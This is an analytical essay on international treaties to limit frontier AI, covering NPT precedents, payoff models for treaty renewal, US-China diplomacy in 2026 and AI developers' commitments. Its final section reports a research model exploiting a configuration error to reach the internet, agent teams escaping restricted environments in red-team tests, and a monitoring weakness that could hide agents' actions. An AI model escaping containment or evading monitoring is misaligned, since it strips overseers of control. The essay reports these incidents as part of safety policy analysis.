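In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided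 with a casting vote. American courts dismissed a separate suit against the United States, holding that they could not enforce Article VI. An AI treaty could avoid some of these obstacles by giving the court jurisdiction from the start and stating how a party must notify another of a complaint.

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession and came into force in 2021. It has 95 signatories, but it binds only its members, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined. It may strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, but no government has yet cut its arsenal because of it.

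### How much the pressure reduced arsenals

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT came into force in 1970, and nearly twice as many by the mid-1980s. Throughout that rise, the nuclear powers knew that the treaty would come up for extension in 1995. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, but the United States and Russia still held 90% of the remaining warheads in January 2025, according to a Swedish institute's figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

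Relations with Moscow and the armed forces' own view of what they needed explain the timing of American warhead cuts much better than NPT diplomacy does, though timing is only a rough test of cause. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,000 in 1994, as the Cold War ended and President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. It then hardly changed for almost a decade, despite the promises made at the 1995 and 2000 review conferences. Between 2003 and 2007 it fell from about 10,000 to 5,700, under the administration that had refused to be judged by the thirteen steps.

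Outside pressure had some effect on testing. The approaching 1995 vote on extending the treaty gave the nuclear powers a reason to commit to a test ban, and the Acronym Institute lists other concessions they made in the weeks before the conference, including new security assurances. The pressure worked best just before a decision that the nuclear powers wanted. Once the treaty had been extended indefinitely, the non-nuclear states had no such decision left to withhold.

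### Why the threat to let a treaty lapse fails

An expiry date would also let the non-frontier states refuse to renew the treaty, but their threat to do so might not be believable. Suppose a leading state gains 10, in any unit, from other states' abstention and loses 4 by performing its own duties. The others gain 3 if they renew the treaty even though the leading state hasn't performed those duties, and lose 2 if the treaty lapses, so they would do better to renew.

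| Outcome | Leading state | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal, leader performs | 6 | More than 3 |
| Renewal, leader does not perform | 10 | 3 |
| Lapse | 0 | −2 |

The leader would give up 4 to prevent a lapse that would make it lose 10. But if the leader has not performed when the expiry date arrives, the others get 3 by renewing and −2 by letting the treaty lapse, so they renew. The leader can foresee this, so it does not perform.

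Doubt about renewal could persuade the leader to meet its obligations. If it thinks there is a probability q that the others will refuse to renew, it expects a payoff of 10(1 − q) from doing nothing and 6 from meeting them, so it should meet them if q is above 0.4. By the final week of the 1995 conference, Canada's proposal to extend the NPT indefinitely had 111 sponsors, which removed most of that doubt. The non-aligned states could therefore demand concessions only in return for avoiding a vote.

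The others could also improve their alternative to renewal by becoming able to build strong models themselves or buy them from a rival supplier. If that made a lapse worth more than 3 to them, they would actually prefer it to renewal without performance. France or South Korea might reach that point, but Paraguay would not.

A smaller penalty might work where letting the treaty lapse would not. Suppose the treaty let members tax the AI sales of a leader that broke its obligations, costing the leader 5 and bringing the others 1. The others would gain by imposing the tax, so the leader would believe the threat and would rather meet its obligations at a cost of 4 than pay the tax. This assumes that the leader could not retaliate, which is doubtful for the United States.

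Shorter treaty terms also help the other states put pressure on the leader. Refusing to renew for one term lowers their payoff by 5, from 3 to −2. If the refusal persuades the leader to perform from then on, and its performance adds 2 to their payoff each term, they recover the loss in the third term. That might be worth trying with one-year terms, but with 25-year terms the recovery would take most of a century.

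Automatic expiry would not by itself commit the other states to going without the treaty, because they could sign it again the next day. They would have to make re-signing slow, for example by requiring every parliament to ratify the treaty again. If the threat failed, that slow procedure would prolong the harm of having no treaty.

### Who benefits from the right to leave

The right to leave the NPT also gives most non-nuclear states little leverage. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two power reactors and to provide fuel oil. North Korea obtained these promises because it could already make plutonium for a bomb, a threat most non-nuclear states could not have matched. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, with the reactors unfinished, and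 many governments still do not recognise it.

Leaving is also easier for powerful countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys several earlier treaties, and the departures it records are by Japan, North Korea and the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once and the Paris climate agreement twice. If the United States left an AI treaty, the limits on everyone else would lose much of their purpose, whereas Kenya's departure would mostly hurt Kenya. An exit clause that applies equally to all members therefore gives the leading states another means of pressure.

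One remedy would be to penalise a state that leaves but keeps what it gained as a member. A leading state that left could, for instance, lose access to other members' chip-making equipment, which would give the Netherlands and Japan a large role in enforcing the rule.

### Review and exit in the AI proposals

Miotti's compute-cap treaty has no expiry date. Its yearly conference would check whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, a test worded like the NPT's. The proposed agency could lift the ban if it found "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. To leave, a member would have to cite extraordinary events, as under the NPT.

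Miotti's proposed treaty sets out no consequences if a review finds that a leading state has not done what it promised. The other members would have more chances to complain, but would otherwise be in the same position as the non-nuclear states since 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely.

Finke considers when a compute limit should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed up to it, that some weaker AI states have not, and that governments would raise it in steps. None of the past treaties he surveys defined success. He rates seven possible conditions for ending the limit by how accurately they would show that AI had become safe to develop, how easily governments could verify them, how much sovereignty they would preserve, and how good the precedents are.

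| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
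| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is familiar and easy to check, but reaching the date doesn't show that AI is safe. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition but the hardest to define. Finke cites researchers who paid testers to attack an AI system's safeguards. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases. After the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had relaxed a limit because of the first result, they would have acted too early.

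Some of the ratings look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high score for verifiability, yet he notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. An incident can also go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare breach did. A developer could meet this condition by not looking very hard for incidents, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause them on purpose. If the limit could end only once a particular country joined the joint project, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

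Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one. That notice period suits countries that could build a data centre that quickly, but it would do little for a country with few chips if the United States decided to leave.

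All seven conditions concern safety, and none covers whether the leading states have shared access, admitted inspectors or paid what they owe, because Finke sets out to manage a limit that binds all members alike. A treaty that let the leading states keep frontier AI would need a separate test for those duties.

### Whether five years is too long

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in the five years between reviews. A cap left at 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Finke's five-year agreement would therefore need someone to lower the limit in the meantime, and two failed reviews in a row would leave the limit unchanged for a decade.

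Ministers would not attend conferences several times a year, so if every kind of review were held that often, leading states would soon send junior officials with no authority to make concessions. It would make more sense to set a different interval for each kind of decision. Technical staff could revise thresholds every few months. Governments could meet once a year to question the leading states about written reports, much as NPT members would have questioned the nuclear powers under the early 2026 draft. The decision on renewal could come every two or three years.

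What happens when a review conference deadlocks matters as much as how often reviews are held. Under the NPT, a failed review leaves the nuclear powers free to carry on. An AI treaty could instead lower the cap by two-thirds each year unless members agree on another figure, which would roughly offset a threefold gain in efficiency. A leading state that wanted a looser cap would then have to negotiate for it, because blocking the final document would no longer help. Members would need to agree on the yearly reduction before signing, since it would be hard to add later. For example, a Dutch attempt to shorten the NPT's review cycle by a single year failed for lack of support.

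### The race at expiry

A short treaty that expires automatically may not force the leading states to keep negotiating, as New START shows. The United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia proposed keeping to the treaty's limits for another year, and at the NPT review that spring Russia and China were still urging Washington to consider this.

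Expiry also gives everyone a date to prepare for, and Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end would use the time before it to get ready. Japan's navy did this with the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built. It began designing the ship in 1934, while the Washington Naval Treaty still capped battleships at about half that size, and laid it down in 1937, the year after the treaty expired. But expiry does not always start a race. The first START treaty expired in December 2009 and its successor took effect only in February 2011, but neither side rebuilt its arsenal in between because neither wanted to.

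Frontier developers would want to train larger models once the treaty expired. Unless it also limited chips, companies could fill data centres with them during its last year and start training on the day it ended. A developer with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months, a thousand times the cap in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study models of any size in between. If governments instead raised the cap threefold at a time, as Finke's gradual approach would allow, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take seven steps, and they could stop at any of them.

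The members could also set different expiry terms for each side's promises. If the treaty let the leading states keep frontier AI subject to limits, those limits and the inspections that enforce them could continue until safety conditions were met. The other states' promise to abstain would lapse every two or three years unless they renewed it. If it lapsed, they could build up to the leaders' limit, so more countries would have strong AI, but no country could exceed the limit.

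This would also make the threat in the earlier example more believable. The other states would still be protected by the leaders' limits after a lapse, so they would lose much less by refusing to renew, and those with strong AI industries might gain. The leading states would have good reason to object, since they would remain bound after the others were free. They might accept if their own limits were loose enough to keep them ahead, but limits that loose would protect the other states less.

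## What the United States and China have accepted and refused

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on frontier AI or agreed to let foreign inspectors check its developers. President Trump rejects international control of AI outright. China's leaders call for human control and equal access, but they have not offered to restrict what Chinese developers may build. The two governments have agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They have also agreed, in conversation only, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

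### Trump's refusal

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. More than twenty countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had signed the call (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). Trump said that the Justice Department would monitor AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

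António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued the opposite on the same day. He said the governments with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibilities, and he asked them to share information about emerging safety risks. This duty, which Trump's speech did not include, is close to the idea behind Article VI of the NPT.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump went further and ruled out governing AI with Xi Jinping, China's president, saying this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Later that day American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

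Federal review of new models is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit "covered frontier models" to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Congress or the president could turn the review into a treaty standard by making it compulsory and sending the results to other governments, but Trump has shown no interest in either step.

Trump's tone softened in November. On 19 November he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulating AI for safety and wanted to work together on reasonable rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, *Trump*, 2026). That week, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). He may object to rules made by many countries but accept rules made by two.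 Accepting bilateral rules would contradict what he said on 29 September, and it would give non-frontier states no more influence than they have now.

### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few while China built its own industry (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

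If the United States will not let China even rent advanced computing power, which a supplier can cut off, it is unlikely to offer China much access in exchange for restraint.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could also apply pressure by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was suspended until late November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Each country can therefore cut off supplies that the other's chip industry wants. So far both have used this power in disputes over trade and technology, and neither has publicly offered to relax its controls if the other limits AI development.

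### Congress after the midterm elections

A bipartisan effort in the Senate to regulate AI stalled before the November elections, in which Republicans did badly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator involved in the effort, said he hoped to return to it after the vote. The new Congress will take office in January 2027. Gopal and Manjunath mention two bills that Congress had set aside, one that would require safety testing and another that would require a kill switch.

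Some Democrats want much more. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, had rejected a moratorium in September, saying "we'll lose the race to China". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good.

Democrats also want stricter chip controls, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times. Their other demand, a law restraining American developers, would give Washington something to offer China and other countries in a treaty, but tighter chip controls would strengthen any suspicion in Beijing that the United States wants limits in order to keep China behind.

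Congress could not impose a treaty on an unwilling president, because a treaty would need his agreement as well as two-thirds of the Senate. A domestic law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Congress could complicate Trump's China policy through hearings and investigations, but that his preferences would remain influential.

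### What China asks for

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China called for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and for the technology to always remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added practical measures, including digital infrastructure, training for developing countries, risk assessment, testing and the exchange of information about threats. At the launch, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan, *Winning the Race*.

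China's principles are hard to reconcile with a treaty modelled on the NPT. China defends every country's equal right to develop AI, so it cannot easily ask most of them to give that right up. Its objection to exclusive groups would apply to Chips for Peace and to Forethought's consortium of nine founders, and arguably to the MIRI draft's council of two, even though China would hold one of the seats. However, China also denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years before joining it in 1992 as one of the five privileged members.

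Neither the initiative nor the plan includes a compute cap, a duty to pause or foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register services that can influence public opinion and pass a security assessment. These rules date from 2023, and much of their purpose is to control what chatbots tell users. They do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

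Xi repeated the main themes in Washington on 24 September 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Taken literally, that last aim would require developers to stop before building a system that people could not control. But Beijing has not set a test for whether people control a system, or said what a developer must do if a system fails it.

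### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

The two governments held one formal round of talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In July a Chinese spokesman said that China was willing to carry out the leaders' "consensus" on AI, though Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) does not explain what it was. Trade negotiators discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, in consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

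After the Washington summit, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and later called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

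Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the agreement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A more exact 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI version could list events such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's network.

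A channel between Washington and Beijing would still leave other countries, such as Australia, uninformed. Only five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state that has a nuclear accident to warn any country the radiation might reach.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Exchanging best practices would not oblige either country to test anything. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was already working.

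The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little in writing. By China's account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI. The American government had published no account by the next day. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Chinese press reported no agreed testing methods, no opening date for the channel and no separate session of the dialogue. If a November round took place, the only result officials made public was an understanding about the armed forces.

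Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters listed two items of business for that meeting, tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent revealed the understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November and described it in two ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. In the other, SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked one vehicle without human approval would break the first rule but might comply with the second.

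The understanding covers more than the Biden–Xi commitment on nuclear weapons, but its standing is weaker because, VOA reported, it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xi's published remarks concern human control of AI in general. Without an agreed text, the next American president could say the understanding meant something else, and other countries could not hold either government to it.

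It would also be difficult to check, because a commander could approve every strike without having time to question the machine's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule would remove some of that advantage if it required a human to spend time on each decision, rather than only to sign it.

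### The duties one by one

In the table, "accepted" means that a government has publicly agreed to the duty, at least in principle, and "discussed" means that it has agreed to talk about it. "Refused" includes duties that fall under Trump's general rejection of international control. "Silent" means that the government does not address the duty in its main statements on AI governance.

| Duty | United States | China |
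|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards | Refused internationally; discussed testing methods with China | Discussed; supports common standards but has not bound its developers |
| Warning of incidents | Accepted, with China only | Accepted, with the United States only |
| Limits on development | Refused | Silent |
| Foreign inspection | Refused | Silent |
| Joint ownership of frontier AI | Refused | Silent |
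| Access for other states | Silent on guarantees; sells under licence | Accepted as a principle, with no guaranteed supply |
| Sharing profits | Silent | Silent |
| Votes for other states | Refused | Accepted in its own organisation, which cannot stop a model |
| Periodic review | Discussed, through the dialogue with China | Discussed, through the dialogue with the United States |
| Human control of military decisions | Accepted orally | Accepted orally, by Bessent's account |

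China's record looks more generous, partly because it has supported general aims and avoided the hardest questions. Its silence on those questions leaves room for negotiation, since a Chinese diplomat could accept a compute cap tomorrow without contradicting anything Beijing has published. But silence also requires no concessions, and China has not had to answer because the Trump administration has refused.

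The duties that the United States and China have both accepted mainly protect them from each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar priorities when they set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the NPT. Non-frontier states could treat the incident channel as a start and ask to join it.

### Racing for advantage or distrusting inspection

American leaders usually cite the race with China as their reason for refusing. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his UN speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

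China's motive is less clear. Gopal and Manjunath suggest that Xi may see regulation as a way of locking in the American lead, and that China has little incentive to freeze the race while it is behind. This is a guess about his reasoning, but it is plausible because a cap as low as the MIRI draft's would lock in that lead.

Distrust could also explain the refusals. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September, the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said that each side saw the other as the obstacle. A government that expects its rival to steal models will probably also expect it to cheat on a treaty.

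The two explanations lead to different remedies. Suppose that, compared with continuing the race, a government gains v from a mutual halt and loses c if it halts while its rival secretly continues. If it puts the probability of undetected cheating at u, its expected gain from halting is v(1 − u) − cu, which is positive only if u is below v/(v + c). With v = 2 and c = 6, it should halt if u is below 25%, and better inspections might bring u below that level. If v is negative because the government would rather win than have both sides stop, inspections cannot change its decision.

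The evidence suggests that the Trump administration's refusals owe more to the AI race than to distrust of China. Trump objects that cooperation would hurt American companies, and he has not said that he would accept a limit if someone could verify it. He was willing to consider international verification in 2025, when he proposed an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. His government has declined to make AI testing compulsory at home, which would require no trust in China. It has accepted human control of military decisions, probably the hardest of these promises to verify. A government acting mainly out of distrust would have done nearly the opposite, although a spoken promise is so easy to make that neither side may have cared about checking it.

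Verification would become the main obstacle once the United States and China both wanted a limit. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Washington asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, Moscow offered three, and they settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal. Work on ways to inspect AI data centres may have little effect on Trump, but it could help a later president avoid the same result.

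### What analysts expect

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote after the May summit that long-term prospects for AI cooperation were promising. Analysts cited by CBS News found no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan, told Global Times in November that the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

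Others expect much less. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg after the Shenzhen meeting that summits were unlikely to bring any substantive change because the United States had already chosen strategic competition. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, likewise expected engagement to manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts, though it covered the whole relationship and was written before the two countries agreed on an incident channel. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) took a position between the two groups, and its full headline adds that readers should not count the two leaders out either.

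The optimists mostly predict more dialogue, and the sceptics mostly doubt that it will lead to limits, so both could be right. The immediate danger is that the dialogue will stop. Bessent handles both AI and trade with China, and the dispute over chips is worsening as the truce nears its end. If the truce fails in January, Beijing could suspend the AI talks, as it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

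## What frontier developers say they would accept

An AI treaty would bind the US and Chinese governments, but the companies that hold the models would have to do most of what it required. Several American developers have gone further than either government by saying publicly that AI development should slow down. Most of their offers depend on rivals doing the same, and none gives a foreign government any rights.

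### From the employees' letter to the November essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among the signatories, though signing did not commit any company to anything. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the tools to be ready but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

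Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty two days later. The companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but any one would gain by continuing while the others stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei made one commitment that did not depend on rival companies doing the same. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

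Amodei's other two steps came with conditions. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but he warned that parts of this would need government support for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance. He wanted to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead.

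Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's version would let a developer keep using stronger models internally, like the one behind the Medicare breach.

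On 22 November, Pachocki called for common limits based on perplexity. He said that publishing OpenAI's own measurements would help its competitors, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Neither his post nor the TechCrunch report on it mentioned another developer that had agreed to his proposal, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

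Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay the same day. He doubted that people could control AI that improved itself without limits, and he rejected the idea that such a future was inevitable (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He proposed no limit of his own, but pointed to a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for every developer to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers. That would slow research only for a while, because if a company cut research to a fifth of its chips and its stock then grew fivefold, it would be using as many chips for research as it now has in total.

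### What OpenAI would rather not build

OpenAI said in its 30 November statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Amodei wrote the same day that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These are the strongest promises any developer has made, but each company would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. Neither has said what evidence would persuade it to stop.

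OpenAI was more specific about the role of government in 2023 than in 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most powerful systems, demand audits and restrict their release. It also suggested that governments or developers might limit how much AI could improve each year. The 2026 statement names no such authority and leaves open what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. OpenAI said in 2023 that the systems of the day did not need this kind of control, so the authority would have had nothing to restrict at the company at that time.

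### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks the US Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Under the limit on self-improvement, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

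How much a wait slows a developer depends on how long it takes to build each new model. If it takes 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that by 12% at most, and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI did most of the work and cut the time to 30 days, a 90-day wait would make each round four times as long. The rule would therefore slow developers far more if progress sped up sharply. The developer could still use its older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

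Amodei also called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of oversight but relies on the companies to regulate themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*). No court could enforce it, and the companies can ignore it without penalty.

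The accord did give the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. That provides some of the government support Amodei wanted. But a president's approval protects the companies less than an exemption passed by Congress would, because a later administration or a customer could still sue over an agreement to hold products back.

Not every signatory thinks the industry should slow down. Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model. Anthropic had moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

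| Developer | Offer | Condition | Conduct by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators; a wait before new models help build others | None for evaluators; a law binding everyone for the longer wait | Evaluators at work; 14-day wait; training delayed |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators; limits on capability | None for evaluators; shared standards for the limits | Some access for evaluators; 11-day pause; one model withdrawn |
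| Meta | Most computing power for customers | Addressed to all developers | Muse delayed by months |
| xAI | Keeping new capabilities from the public | None stated | Signed the accord |
| Google DeepMind | Support for pacing | None stated | Google signed the accord |

### Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay, but it was Altman who matched its commitment on evaluators (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Musk has stated xAI's position mostly in short posts. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

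No Chinese developer signed the accord, and Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries. Chinese companies have made earlier promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI joined Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others in pledging not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they set themselves. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on testing, security and transparency, which contained no duty to stop.

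Chinese state media have been hostile to the American proposals. According to Alberto, Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. A Chinese developer that endorsed the plan would be siding with an American competitor against its own country's state media. DeepSeek could far more easily accept limits that Beijing had negotiated.

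### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring.

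OpenAI decided on its own that this was enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

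OpenAI also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as intended. By early December the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

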